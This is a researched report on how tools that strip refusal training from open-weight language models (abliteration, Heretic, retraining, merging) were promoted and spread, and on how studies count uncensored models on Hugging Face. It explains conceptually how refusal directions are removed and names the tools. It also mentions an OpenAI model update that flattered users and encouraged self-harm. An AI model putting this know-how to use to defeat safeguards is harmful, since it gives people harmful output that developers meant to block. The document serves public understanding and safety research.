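# How tools that remove safety behaviour from open AI models are announced, shared and adopted

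## Open models, refusals and the places where models are shared

A large language model produces text by running its input through billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets during training. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers, and the public can use those models only through a website, an app or a paid connection for programmers. Other developers release open-weight models, publishing the weights as files that anyone can download, run and alter. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models has 20.9 billion weights and takes up less than 14 gigabytes. It runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

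Many people call such models "open source", which is usually inaccurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review commissioned by the British government and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a scale of release that runs from models no outsider can use to models whose weights, training data and code anyone may use for any purpose. Most published models fall somewhere in between. Meta, for instance, releases the weights of its Llama models under a restrictive licence but does not release the training code. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of open-model adoption, calls "open-weight" the most precise term. The distinction between open-source and open-weight models makes little practical difference to removing refusals, because the weights alone are enough.

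Publishing a model's weights lets hospitals and small companies adapt it to their own needs and keep their data on their own machines. They could never pay to develop a leading model themselves, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that open weights distribute power and are easier for safety researchers to study. It also puts the most advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, so tools that remove refusals can be used on very capable models.

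### Why models refuse, and why nobody can recall a copy

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that its developer considers harmful. OpenAI, for example, trained the gpt-oss models to refuse "a wide range of content", including illicit advice, and to keep refusing when users try to persuade them otherwise. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, describes "legions of workers" who instruct the big companies' models when and how to refuse. Some harmful requests still get through, and users complain that models refuse innocuous ones.

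On a closed model, refusal training is one of several safeguards. The company can also filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and close accounts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a developer cannot enforce these other safeguards after releasing the weights. A developer can ship a filter with an open-weight model, but whoever runs the model can trivially switch it off. The refusal behaviour learned in training is stored in the weights, so every copy of the model includes it. An open model therefore relies on refusal training more than a closed one does, and people who want an open model to answer everything try to remove the refusal behaviour.

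Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases to illustrate the problem of recalling a model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its open-weight models. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people and programs were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main host for open models. OpenAI had acknowledged the problem in the model card it published on the day of release, warning that determined attackers could retrain the models to get past their refusals and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

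A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model, but nobody has to install it, and the old file still works. A host can delete a model from its site, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a motivated person can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer also cannot see how the model is used, because it runs on the user's own computer and needs no internet connection. Evidence about the spread of altered models therefore comes mostly from public traces (uploads, counters, code and posts) and only rarely from direct observation of use.

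### Safety removal and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. Phrasing the request as a poem has sometimes worked. Jailbreaks can succeed against both closed and open models, but they don't change the weights, so the model's refusals remain in place for the next user. The developer of a closed model can train it against a known jailbreak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing contest between developers who close such gaps and attackers who look for new ones.

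Safety removal is a lasting change to a model's weights meant to stop it refusing requests. One person makes the change, and everyone who downloads the resulting file gets its effect without having to word prompts skilfully. Altered models therefore spread differently from jailbreaks, which people share as text that may stop working next month. The altered file will behave in ten years as it does today.

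Some companies let customers retrain closed models on the company's own servers, and Casper and colleagues note that several studies have weakened safeguards this way. The company still holds the weights and can withdraw them. Retraining for an innocent purpose can also weaken a model's refusals as a side effect. This falls outside the definition of safety removal because it is unintended, although the resulting model may behave much like one whose safeguards were removed deliberately.

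10a Labs, in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of the supply chain for altered models by an AI security company, describes three families of technique:

- Editing the weights directly, or abliteration, suppresses the model's internal representation of refusal without retraining it.
- Retraining continues the model's training so that it learns to comply where it used to decline.
- Merging blends a model that has already lost its refusals with another model, usually to gain some ability such as stronger reasoning.

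Research from 2024 found that refusal is easy to isolate inside a model, and abliteration builds on that finding. Merging differs slightly from the other methods because it mostly passes on a removal that someone else has already done.

### Where models, code and news circulate

Hugging Face stores each model in a repository, a public folder that holds the weights and usually a descriptive page called a model card. The company's documentation lists over 2 million models, and *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026. Most of them attract almost no attention, so an upload is weak evidence that anybody wanted the model. After the paper excluded recent uploads and very small repositories, fewer than 7% of the remaining 967,002 had received two or more "likes", which users give to show appreciation.

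The site also records which model an altered model came from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the labels that uploaders attach to their models to draw family trees. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations, some retrained and many only compressed. If the uploaders declare the parent, an uncensored model appears in such a tree as a child of the developer's release, and its compressed versions appear as grandchildren.

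A quantized copy of a model stores each weight with less precision, which shrinks the file enough to fit on an ordinary computer, so more people can run it. 10a Labs calls accounts that remove safety behaviour and upload the result "producers", and accounts that mainly repackage those models as quantized copies "redistributors".

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, stores code, including programs that remove safety behaviour, such as Heretic, and applications built on uncensored models, such as chatbots and security tools. Ollama is a program that installs and runs models on a user's own machine, and it has its own online catalogue. 10a Labs observes that developers can build a model from that catalogue into an application with a single command. Models are also shared outside these three services. Both 10a Labs and Lambert and Brand say their figures leave out ModelScope, a Chinese host, and 10a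 Labs says its figures also leave out private repositories and direct downloads.

Makers and enthusiasts announce models and tools on Reddit, which has forums for different subjects; on X, in short posts; on Hacker News, where programmers share and debate links; and on Discord, a chat service. Posts on Reddit, X and Hacker News usually stay public and carry a date, so researchers can find them more easily than Discord conversations, many of which are visible only to members.

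### What downloads and stars record

Almost every claim about the popularity of an uncensored model is based on a counter, which is easy to misread. *Models Download Stats*, a page of Hugging Face's documentation, explains that a model may consist of many files, so the site picks certain files as markers and adds one download each time anyone requests a marker file. Requests for information about the file count too, even when its contents are not fetched. A program that checks once a night whether a model has changed can therefore add thirty downloads a month.

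Hugging Face counts downloads even more loosely for GGUF, a common format for quantized copies. It counts every GGUF file, and a repository may offer the same model at several levels of compression, so a user who copies the whole repository registers several downloads. Hugging Face says that most people download a single file, but overcounting can still affect uncensored models, which redistributors often publish in this format.

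Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* says that download figures "are not deduplicated by user", so one person's repeat downloads can count more than once. An organisation that wants to estimate how many separate people downloaded its models can buy anonymized request logs as an addition to an enterprise subscription. Those logs cover only its own repositories, and outside researchers have only the public totals. For datasets, all requests from one internet address within five minutes count once, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*. Download figures for datasets and models are therefore not comparable, even though the site calls both "downloads".

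Download counts can overstate or understate how much a model is used. Lambert and Brand list bots, automated software tests and repeated fetching among the things that inflate the totals, especially for small models. They also note that a company can download a model once, keep it on its own servers and run a large service from that copy, which adds only one to the count. Even so, they find that download figures correlate strongly with the other measures of use available to them and show the same trends. This supports using downloads to compare large model families such as Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, which is what they set out to do. Downloads are a much less reliable measure for a single uncensored model with a few thousand downloads, because one busy script could account for a good part of the total.

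Likes on Hugging Face are closer to a deliberate human act than downloads are, but the two counts measure different things. Across 66,909 models, Wu and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between likes and monthly downloads, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. They also report that quantized models showed contrasting patterns under the two measures, so how popular these copies appear can depend on which measure is used.

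GitHub's equivalent is the star, which lets people find a project again later and show appreciation to its maintainer (GitHub, *Saving repositories with stars*). Each star belongs to an account, and anyone can look up which accounts have starred a public project. Stars therefore avoid the worst problem with download counts, which is that a script fetching the code every night inflates them. But a person can star a program without ever opening it, or run it daily without starring it. Stars can also influence adoption. Many of GitHub's rankings depend on them, and *What's in a GitHub Star?* (Borges and Tulio Valente, 2018) found that three out of four developers check the number of stars before they use a project or contribute to it. A tool that gains stars from a burst of publicity may later gain users because of those stars, so the star count is hard to treat as a simple record of demand.

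### The dispute over names

The community calls a model "uncensored" after its safety behaviour has been removed. The word implies that a refusal is censorship and that the company that trained the model to refuse is the censor. The full title of Heretic, as 10a Labs lists it, is "Fully automatic censorship removal for language models". Its developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, complained in the NPR report on WXXI News of a "very small set of entities" that decide what is acceptable. "Decensored" also implies that the company imposed censorship, but it emphasises that somebody else has undone it.

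"Safety-stripped" reverses the judgement. 10a Labs uses it side by side with "uncensored", which it puts in quotation marks. The word presents refusals as protection and the producer as the person who took the protection away. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, goes further in CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe*, where it describes these models as having "every safety guardrail deliberately removed". That is probably too strong for some of them. OpenAI filtered hazardous material, particularly on biosecurity, out of the text from which the gpt-oss models learned, and an end to refusals does not by itself put that material back. (How much the filtering achieved is uncertain: Casper and colleagues cite a test that found it ineffective.)

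"Censorship" and "safety" each suit some refusals better than others. Refusing an innocuous question protects nobody, so "censorship" is an arguable name for that, but it is a poor name for refusing to help plan a school shooting. Safety removal targets refusal in general, so the same altered model may answer both requests, and people who argue about the label often have different requests in mind. No neutral term has caught on. "Safety removal" favours the developers because it accepts their account of what refusals are for. People who make the altered models are better served by "uncensored model", which also has the practical advantage that uploaders use it.

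The choice of words also affects which models researchers can find. 10a Labs found the models it studied partly by searching Hugging Face for keywords in English, Chinese and Japanese, and partly by checking everything that known prolific producers had published. Both methods could easily miss an altered model with a plain name from an account that nobody was watching.

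## What the announcements said and how they travelled, 2023 to 2026

The *New York Times* used the label "uncensored" in a headline on 2 July 2023. *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* (Thompson, 2023) described a new wave of chatbots "developed far from the epicenter of the A.I. boom" that lacked many of the guardrails Google and OpenAI had put on theirs. Two later announcements also drew attention from outside the hobby. A tutorial posted on Hugging Face in June 2024 explained how to remove safety behaviour, and a program called Heretic, announced in November 2025, removed it automatically. Much of the publicity came from people who disapproved of safety removal.

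### Eric Hartford and the quarrel of 2023

Eric Hartford developed WizardLM-Uncensored, one of the chatbots in the dispute. 404 Media, an American technology outlet, described him as a former Microsoft software engineer who had been releasing "uncensored" models based on Meta's Llama. Hartford had to retrain his models, because the research behind abliteration did not appear until 2024. He published both a finished model and an argument for why it should exist, and the headlines were about the argument.

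He made his case on his blog, in an essay called "Uncensored Models". GPT News Room's *Uncensored Chatbots Fuel a Controversial Debate on Free Speech* (2023), a blog's rewrite of the *Times* article, reduced his argument to a dispute over ownership and control, about who decides what a chatbot on your own machine will answer.

Hartford was combative towards his opponents. In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain why his essay was wrong. He said he chose a machine because it was more likely to be civil than his human opponents, whom he accused of "shrill demagoguery". He allowed that both sides had some validity but called his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct". His blog profile names two more of his models, Dolphin and Samantha, and gives addresses for donations in ordinary money and cryptocurrency.

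Some enthusiasts thought the makers of these models were under attack. *LLM Finetuning*, an undated web page, reproduces a list of the year's posts on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own computers. In the first post, a user asks readers to support the maker of an uncensored model and claims that someone on Hugging Face was harassing him and trying to get him fired and his model taken down. The post gives only one side of the dispute. In the next, a user accuses OpenAI of wanting a government licensing system to crack down on open models.

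The *Times* article spread quickly. GPT News Room published its rewrite on the same day, and somebody reposted the original on a discussion forum. The First Amendment Coalition, an American free-speech group, carried a summary that dates the article to 3 July and raises the question of what can be done about the new chatbots given "the vital role of free speech in the U.S." The summary is garbled. Its opening sentence describes chatbots downloading other chatbots, and it misspells the name of Gary Marcus, a psychologist who warned that people could easily retrain an uncensored model for disinformation campaigns. Its readers still learned that such models existed and that independent programmers were making them.

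In a post on its website titled "Supporting the Open Source AI Community", the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz named Hartford among the developers it was supporting. 404 Media reported that the money was a grant, not an investment, and was meant to let developers work "without the pressure to generate financial returns". The firm did not say how much it was giving. An announcement on an investor's website reaches founders and other investors, few of whom would have followed a Reddit forum for hobbyists.

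In September 2023, Slashdot, a long-running technology news site, ran a story about a newly released open model, and one commenter asked why anyone considered it news. The commenter wrote that Hugging Face was "jam-packed full of 'uncensored' models" and that anyone could retrain a model with public weights to be uncensored. The commenter was already running a model from the WizardLM Uncensored line. This is one person's impression, not a count, but it suggests that press coverage was reaching people who had not heard of these models, months after enthusiasts had begun using them.

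### The tutorial of June 2024

On 13 June 2024 Maxime Labonne published an abliteration tutorial on Hugging Face. The German technology magazine t3n covered it the same day in *Abliteration*, which introduced Labonne as a renowned AI expert and presented his method as a way to remove the built-in restriction of every language model.

The method relied on a finding in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi and colleagues, 2024). As a model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers that each layer updates, and a "direction" is a particular pattern in that list. According to *Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, Arditi and colleagues linked refusals in several popular chat models to one such pattern. Removing it made the models refuse less, and adding it could make them refuse even harmless requests.

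t3n's claim was wrong because it expanded "several popular chat models" to "every language model", and because the method works only on open-weight models. Later coverage of Heretic exaggerated in much the same way.

People who followed Labonne's tutorial could apply the method to later releases too, whereas those who downloaded WizardLM-Uncensored had a single altered model that would soon be out of date. According to t3n, Labonne promoted the method as direct and requiring no retraining. He also argued that if refusals are so easy to remove, the training that instils them is fragile. Developers of models could use that argument as readily as people who wanted to remove refusals.

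t3n did not treat the tutorial as a scandal. It called refusal a basically sensible safety feature that sometimes blocks proper requests, and it wrote of "restrictions" where Hartford's supporters would have written "censorship". It also warned that the procedure was fairly complex. Readers who felt skilled enough, it added, could try it with a library on GitHub and the code in Labonne's post. So a short news item for a general technology audience explained the idea, raised some ethical questions and told readers where to find the means.

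### Heretic's first readers

Seventeen months later, in November 2025, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic on GitHub. The tool removed most of the complexity. Weidmann, a German mathematician and programmer already known to Linux users for his earlier software, died on 29 November 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot*, a summary of an article by the German outlet heise.

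According to the project's page, which the aggregator Feedbagel reproduces, Heretic "removes censorship (aka 'safety alignment')" from language models "without expensive post-training". The page also says that the tool works "completely automatically" and that the altered model "retains as much of the original model's capabilities as possible". The first claim states the tool's purpose, and its parenthesis dismisses the model developers' own term for refusal training. The other claims are about cost, effort and quality, as they might be for any software.

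The claim about quality was based on a measurement. Heretic searches for a change to the weights that keeps both the number of refusals and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model low. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. If P is the original model's probability for a word and Q is the altered model's, the divergence in its standard form is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all the words. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. A low value on harmless prompts means the altered model still predicts roughly what the original did.

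That is evidence that the edited model resembles the original, but not necessarily that it is as capable. A model could closely match the original on short, easy prompts and still do worse on a long mathematical problem. *Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety* notes that structured reasoning is among the abilities most sensitive to this kind of editing. It also cites the project's own warnings that results vary with hardware and software and that benchmarks are no substitute for human evaluation. The careful wording, "as much … as possible", was therefore justified, but other people rarely kept it when they described the tool.

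On 17 November 2025, Heretic was among the top ten posts on Hacker News, where users' votes help decide what appears on the front page. Hacker News Highlights, a podcast that recaps the site's leading posts, listed it third in *Anthropic's paper criticized, Open-source Zig book released* (2025) and put it in the episode's title. Programmers who had come to read about a programming language book or a disputed Anthropic paper found Heretic alongside them.

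Users on Hacker News began with thanks. One called the project "valuable for local LLM users like me" and argued that companies say "safety" when they mean protecting their own interests. Another called it "extremely important work" and worried that people were replacing their own moral judgement with the values companies build into their models.

When somebody asked for examples, users listed times a model had annoyed them by refusing to give song lyrics, name a film from a still, translate an insult, or help with a phone that its owner had already unlocked. The word "censorship" won Heretic sympathy from these users, but most of their complaints concerned ChatGPT or Gemini, which Heretic could not alter because their weights are not public. One user complained that the model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, would not discuss Taiwan. Another replied that the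 first release answered such questions when people ran it themselves, and that the company's app, which Heretic could not alter either, was cutting the answers off.

Others objected after looking at what Heretic did. One user read the sample requests it loads, found child abuse and self-harm among them, and thought this a strange basis for defending intellectual diversity. Another argued that, with its default settings, Heretic would make a model willing to plan a terrorist attack while leaving political censorship in place. A defender answered that the worst requests provoke the strongest refusals, so a change that overcomes those should also work on milder ones. In a copy of the same discussion, a Hacker News user rejected the word "censorship" because a language model is not a person and has no speech to suppress.

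Weidmann's posts to regular users were quieter. Writing on r/LocalLLaMA as -p-e-w-, he announced one new version by crediting a contributor who had "finally found a clean way" to support models that can also interpret images. He noted that Heretic altered only the part of such a model that handles text, promised "more exciting stuff" and signed off with "Cheers :)". Apart from its subject, the post read like an ordinary software release note. Other discussions on the forum covered the program's memory requirements and its tendency to count some acceptable answers as refusals. People who used the tool evidently wanted to know whether it worked and didn't need to be told again why it was worth using.

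Promoters were much less restrained. One promoter, posting on the social-media service Damus, promised the "same model, same intelligence", but said that now "it never says no". The promoter told readers they did not need to understand how a model works inside, and ended the pitch with "Your AI. Your rules.", a slogan that resembles Hartford's 2023 argument about ownership. The post omitted the documentation's warnings that results vary.

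### Trending lists and alarmed newspapers

By March 2026 Heretic had reached readers who followed neither Reddit nor Hacker News. AIToolly's *Heretic* (2026), a notice dated 17 March, recorded it on GitHub Trending, the site's list of projects currently attracting attention. AIToolly called it a "new tool", although it was four months old. Being on the list can help a project stay there, because it brings visitors and some of them add stars.

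On 5 March, *Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety* warned security professionals that the project was "gaining traction quickly" and told them not to rely on a model's refusals as a security control. The article withheld instructions for disabling safeguards but linked to the project and to two Reddit discussions of it. A warning like this can hardly avoid helping people find the tool, because security staff need to know its name and the name is enough for anyone to find it.

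The *Financial Times* brought the story to a much broader public on 25 May 2026, in a report that the Irish Times reprinted as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The newspaper named Heretic and said it was available on GitHub. It had used the tool to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3, and it worked with Alice, an AI safety group, to test altered models. Alice had not notified Meta, Google or GitHub before taking its findings to the newspaper. Security researchers often give a company time to repair a flaw before publishing it, but no repair could have reached the copies already downloaded.

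The report also gave Weidmann's own figures a large audience. He told the newspaper that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 "decensored" models since its release, and that users had downloaded those models 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4, a new Google model, within 90 minutes of its release. These claims supported the newspaper's warning, but they would have worked equally well in an advertisement for Heretic. The *Financial Times* attributed all three to Weidmann and did not say that it had checked them.

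Other outlets soon retold the story. Futurism's *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes*, written for a popular technology audience, added a line from the project's page, saying that Heretic was "so powerful" because it worked "completely automatically". Dr. Web's *Heretic-Tool*, in the German trade press, addressed medium-sized companies that had built products on Llama or Gemma and might now face questions about liability. Some claims became stronger as writers repeated them.

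| Claim | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Ability after the change | The project's page, in Feedbagel: as much as possible of the original's | Damus: "same intelligence" |
| Time needed | The Irish Times: less than ten minutes for Llama 3.3 | Dr. Web: less than ten minutes for both Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 |
| Skill needed | The Irish Times: people with little expertise can get altered models that are already online | Futurism: the tool itself requires little expertise |
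| What one altered model produced | The Irish Times: code to steal credit card information | Futurism: a virus that does so |

Futurism subtly changed the claim about skill. The *Financial Times* had said that downloading a finished model took little expertise, which is different from saying that making one did. But it also quoted Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago, who said that removing safety features had become "much easier for the average person", so Futurism was not far off. Still, the promoter on Damus and the outlets sounding the alarm had exaggerated in the same direction. Saying that anybody can use the tool and that it always works helps both to sell it and to frighten people about it.

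The posts and articles show what people said, where they said it and often on which day, but not how many readers went on to try Heretic or download an altered model. Weidmann's running totals do not separate people who came from a newspaper from people who were already on r/LocalLLaMA. Those totals rose steeply. HeadTopics reported that he eventually put downloads of models made with Heretic at more than 100 million on Hugging Face alone, nearly eight times the figure he had given in May. DonanımHaber, a Turkish technology site, reported more than 43,000 stars for the project on GitHub. Press coverage may have contributed to the increase, but developers were also releasing new models for people to alter during those months.

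### From "my chatbot" to "within 90 minutes"

The argument for freedom from censorship changed least. Hartford and the Damus post both presented it as a matter of ownership. Weidmann used the word "censorship" in the first sentence of his project's page and later argued for control over AI as a form of freedom of thought. Labonne's tutorial is the exception. According to t3n, he was showing that safety training is weak, and he did not need to persuade readers that it was wrong.

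Ease became a stronger selling point with each episode. In 2024 t3n told its readers that abliteration was complex. By the end of 2025 Weidmann could advertise a program that did the work without supervision, and people no longer needed a strong reason to use it. Someone only mildly curious about an unrestricted model would never have retrained one, but might well run a program or download a file that somebody else had made with it.

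Claims about preserved ability addressed a complaint that people still made after Heretic's release, that abliteration made models worse. In a Hacker News exchange from about May 2026, one user said that every abliterated model they had tried, whether made with Heretic or not, was worse than the original and often still refused or produced nonsense. Another said that developers had begun training models to resist abliteration by spreading refusal more widely through the weights. These are individual reports, but they explain why Weidmann's page promised to limit the damage as well as end refusals.

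The newest claim was about speed after a model's release. A user in the same exchange called the removal of censorship from open-weight models a "solved" problem, saying that somebody will have uploaded a version made with Heretic within a few days of a release. That was an estimate of how soon most people could expect to find an altered model, while Weidmann's 90 minutes with Gemma 4 showed how soon an expert could make one. When Google announces a new Gemma, the publicity has people looking for it, and a producer who moves quickly can offer them an uncensored version while they are still interested.

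### The notices of July and November 2026

On 5 July 2026 Weidmann posted a notice warning that he might soon be permanently unable to develop software. The German computing magazine c't interviewed him at length in October on topics including the mathematics behind Heretic, and he released version 2.0 of the tool in November. DonanımHaber reported that this version added options to reduce repetition, padding and excessive flattery in a model's answers, which extended Heretic beyond removing refusals.

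On 28 November Weidmann published a notice titled "Farewell" and archived the project, which on GitHub makes it read-only. He argued that AI would become a lens through which people see the world, so control over the models they use would increasingly be a question of freedom of thought. In such times, he concluded, people should be proud to be called heretics, a reference to the name of his program, Heretic. His argument was broader than that of Hartford, who had defended a person's right to decide how a program on his own computer behaves.

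He named no successor. According to DonanımHaber, he suggested that community members gather on Discord or Matrix, another chat service, and decide for themselves how to continue. *Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety* identifies the program's licence as version 3 of the GNU Affero General Public License, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code if they pass on the same rights. Archiving a project does not withdraw that licence, so the community does not need anyone's permission to continue. Somebody still had to maintain a copy, and other users had to agree on which copy to follow. DonanımHaber described the project's future as uncertain.

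## Counts of uncensored models on Hugging Face

Published counts of uncensored models on Hugging Face range from 3,471 to 12,360, and both figures come from a study that 10a Labs reported in September 2026. The lower figure counts only originals, meaning first uploads of models after safety removal. Adding repositories for compressed copies, merged models and datasets gives the higher one.

Other counts fall in between. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) found 8,608 repositories by searching for words such as "uncensored". In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of cybercrime, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 models, partly from the links between models and their training data. According to the NPR report on WXXI News at the end of May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

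| Source | Data up to | How it found models | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 1 July 2025 | Mostly keywords, then a classifier that used links between models | Models judged to lack safeguards, including copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | 9 September 2025 | Keywords in names, tags and descriptions | Repositories of text-generating models, including copies | 8,608 |
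| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | Keywords and known producers' accounts, then an AI classifier | Originals only, or all related repositories | 3,471 or 12,360 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Not stated | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |

The differences between these totals do not measure growth. Lin and colleagues' figure is about 3,000 higher than Sokhansanj's, although their data stop two months earlier. Uncensored models are a very small part of the site. Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories made up less than half of one per cent of the models on Hugging Face at the time, and the 10a Labs total is about the same share of the 2.67 million repositories that Wu and colleagues counted in February 2026.

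### Keywords and family ties

Sokhansanj wrote a script that searched repository names, tags and model cards for terms that uploaders use to advertise safety removal. Some terms were specific, such as "uncensored" and "decensor", but others were much looser, including "unlock", "freed" and "roleplay". A match on "roleplay" is weak evidence of safety removal because people can train a model to play fictional characters without changing its refusals. The script then excluded other kinds of AI, such as image generators, and kept the ambiguous cases. Sokhansanj describes the remaining models as modified with the "likely intention" of weakening their safeguards, but he tested only 20 of them.

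Labels on models can be missing or misleading, so Lin and colleagues tried to identify uncensored models by looking at related models and datasets. One model's page did not say whether it had any safeguards, but it listed a training dataset known to contain harmful material, so they inferred that the model was probably uncensored. To do this for thousands of models, they built a network linking models and datasets to those they were derived from, whether by retraining, merging, compression or other means.

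The program UFinder turns each model's description into a long list of numbers, then updates that list using the model's neighbours in the network. In simplified notation, the new list for a model v is h′ᵥ = Σ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ, where hᵤ is the list for a neighbour u, W is a grid of numbers learned in training, and αᵥᵤ is the weight UFinder gives that neighbour. The weights for each model add up to 1. Finally, UFinder converts the new list into two probabilities, censored and uncensored, and picks the higher.

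Lin and colleagues trained UFinder on 1,218 models labelled uncensored and 1,218 labelled censored, along with 171 labelled datasets. They held back a fifth of the examples at a time for testing. About 99% of the models UFinder flagged as uncensored were labelled that way (precision), and it flagged about 99% of all the models labelled uncensored (recall). Simple keyword matching labelled 74% of the same models correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

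That comparison is useful evidence against keyword searches, but the 99% figure probably overstates how well UFinder works. The uncensored examples were either advertised as uncensored or listed in a directory of such models. The censored ones came from companies and other established organisations, whose model pages described safety training. A hobbyist's altered model with a plain name and a vague description resembles neither group, and is the kind of model a keyword search misses.

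The network also played a smaller part in the search than the paper's summary suggests. UFinder examined only 17,104 candidates, although Lin and colleagues describe finding uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. Most of the candidates came from searches for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW". The network's links helped to sort these candidates, but UFinder could not identify uncensored models that were missing from the list.

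A larger difference is that Lin and colleagues count any model that lacks proper safeguards as "uncensored", even if it never had them. Their list includes GPT-J, an early open model, and Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary release by the French company Mistral, although nobody removed safety behaviour from either. Mistral-7B-v0.1 is their most downloaded example, with almost 20 million downloads.

Lin and colleagues count 11,598 models with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million altogether. The ten most downloaded models account for nearly half of that total, and most of the ten are ordinary developers' releases. The total therefore overstates demand for safety removal, since it includes many downloads by people who simply wanted Mistral's model. Sokhansanj, who searched for signs of deliberate alteration, tracked 43.1 million downloads.

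### From 17,727 candidates to 3,471 originals

10a Labs used 55 search terms and the complete output of 15 prolific producers to compile a list of 17,727 candidate repositories published since January 2024. It then used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to sort them into five categories: original, compressed copy, merge, malicious dataset or false positive. GPT-5 rejected 5,367 candidates, about 30% of the list, leaving 12,360.

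Of the 12,360 repositories, 178 are datasets that people can use to retrain a model, and 12,182 are models. The models include 547 merges, most of which inherit an earlier removal of safety behaviour, and 8,164 compressed copies of models that somebody had already altered. The remaining 3,471 are originals.

Removing a model's safety behaviour once can lead to several repositories on Hugging Face. For example, a producer might remove the refusals from one of Google's Gemma models and upload the result. If two redistributors then upload compressed copies and a hobbyist uploads a merge of the altered model with another, the site has four repositories, and a search for "abliterated" may well return all of them. The figure of 3,471 is therefore the better estimate of how often people have removed safety behaviour, while 12,182 is closer to the number of places on the site where someone could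 have found a model without its refusals.

Even 10a Labs' figure of 3,471 counts repositories rather than distinct models. Two producers who alter the same Gemma release therefore add two originals to the count, and a producer who uploads a second attempt separately adds another.

The other studies' counts look much more similar once compressed copies are excluded. Lin and colleagues classed 8,647 of their models as compressed, which leaves 2,951. Sokhansanj found files in GGUF, the common format for compressed copies, in at least 4,609 repositories, so at most 3,999 had none. Without the copies, the counts from all three studies are roughly 3,000 to 4,000.

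Some of that agreement must be luck. 10a Labs covers several more months than the other two but leaves out everything from 2023, including the first wave of WizardLM-Uncensored models. Lin and colleagues' remainder still includes merges and models that never had safeguards. Sokhansanj's may include copies in other compressed formats. Still, most of the repositories in all these totals are probably copies or near-copies, and the number of separate alterations was probably in the low thousands.

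### One technique or all of them

NPR's figure covers only abliterated models, while the other three counts also cover models retrained to stop refusing. NPR does not say whether its 6,000 models include compressed copies, but they almost certainly do. 10a Labs found only 3,471 originals made by any technique up to early March 2026, with about 338 added a month recently. At that rate, there would have been about 4,500 originals by the end of May, well short of 6,000.

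The tenfold rise since 2024 measures growth only if NPR ran the same search for both years, and NPR does not say whether it did. The word "abliterated" was new in 2024, and Labonne's tutorial came out that June. A search for the word would have found few models that year, no matter how many people were removing safety behaviour by retraining.

The same report cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, which found that abliterated models now outnumber those altered by other methods on Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the margin is hard to establish because many uploaders do not say what they did. 10a Labs could not identify the technique from the descriptions of 21% of its originals. Lin and colleagues attributed 548 models to abliteration in July 2025, but they counted compressed copies of abliterated models under compression,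 so the total was higher.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. This total is only slightly above NPR's, although a search for three labels should find far more models than a search for one, especially two months later. The most likely explanation is that the searches covered different fields. An uploader can put "abliterated" in a model's name without adding it as a tag, and a search of tags would then miss the model.

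### Errors in both directions

All of these counts rely on how uploaders describe their models, and an uploader can call a model "uncensored" to attract attention even if the alteration didn't work. 10a Labs rejected 30% of its candidates, which gives some idea of how many false matches a broad search can produce. If the same share of Sokhansanj's list were mistaken, about 6,000 repositories would remain. However, he used different search terms, so his error rate could be higher or lower.

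Models that a search misses are harder to spot than models it wrongly includes. Sokhansanj acknowledges that his search may have missed models whose makers used other names for the removal of safety behaviour. No study has tested a random sample of all the models on Hugging Face for missing refusals, so there is no good estimate of how many unlabelled models the searches overlook.

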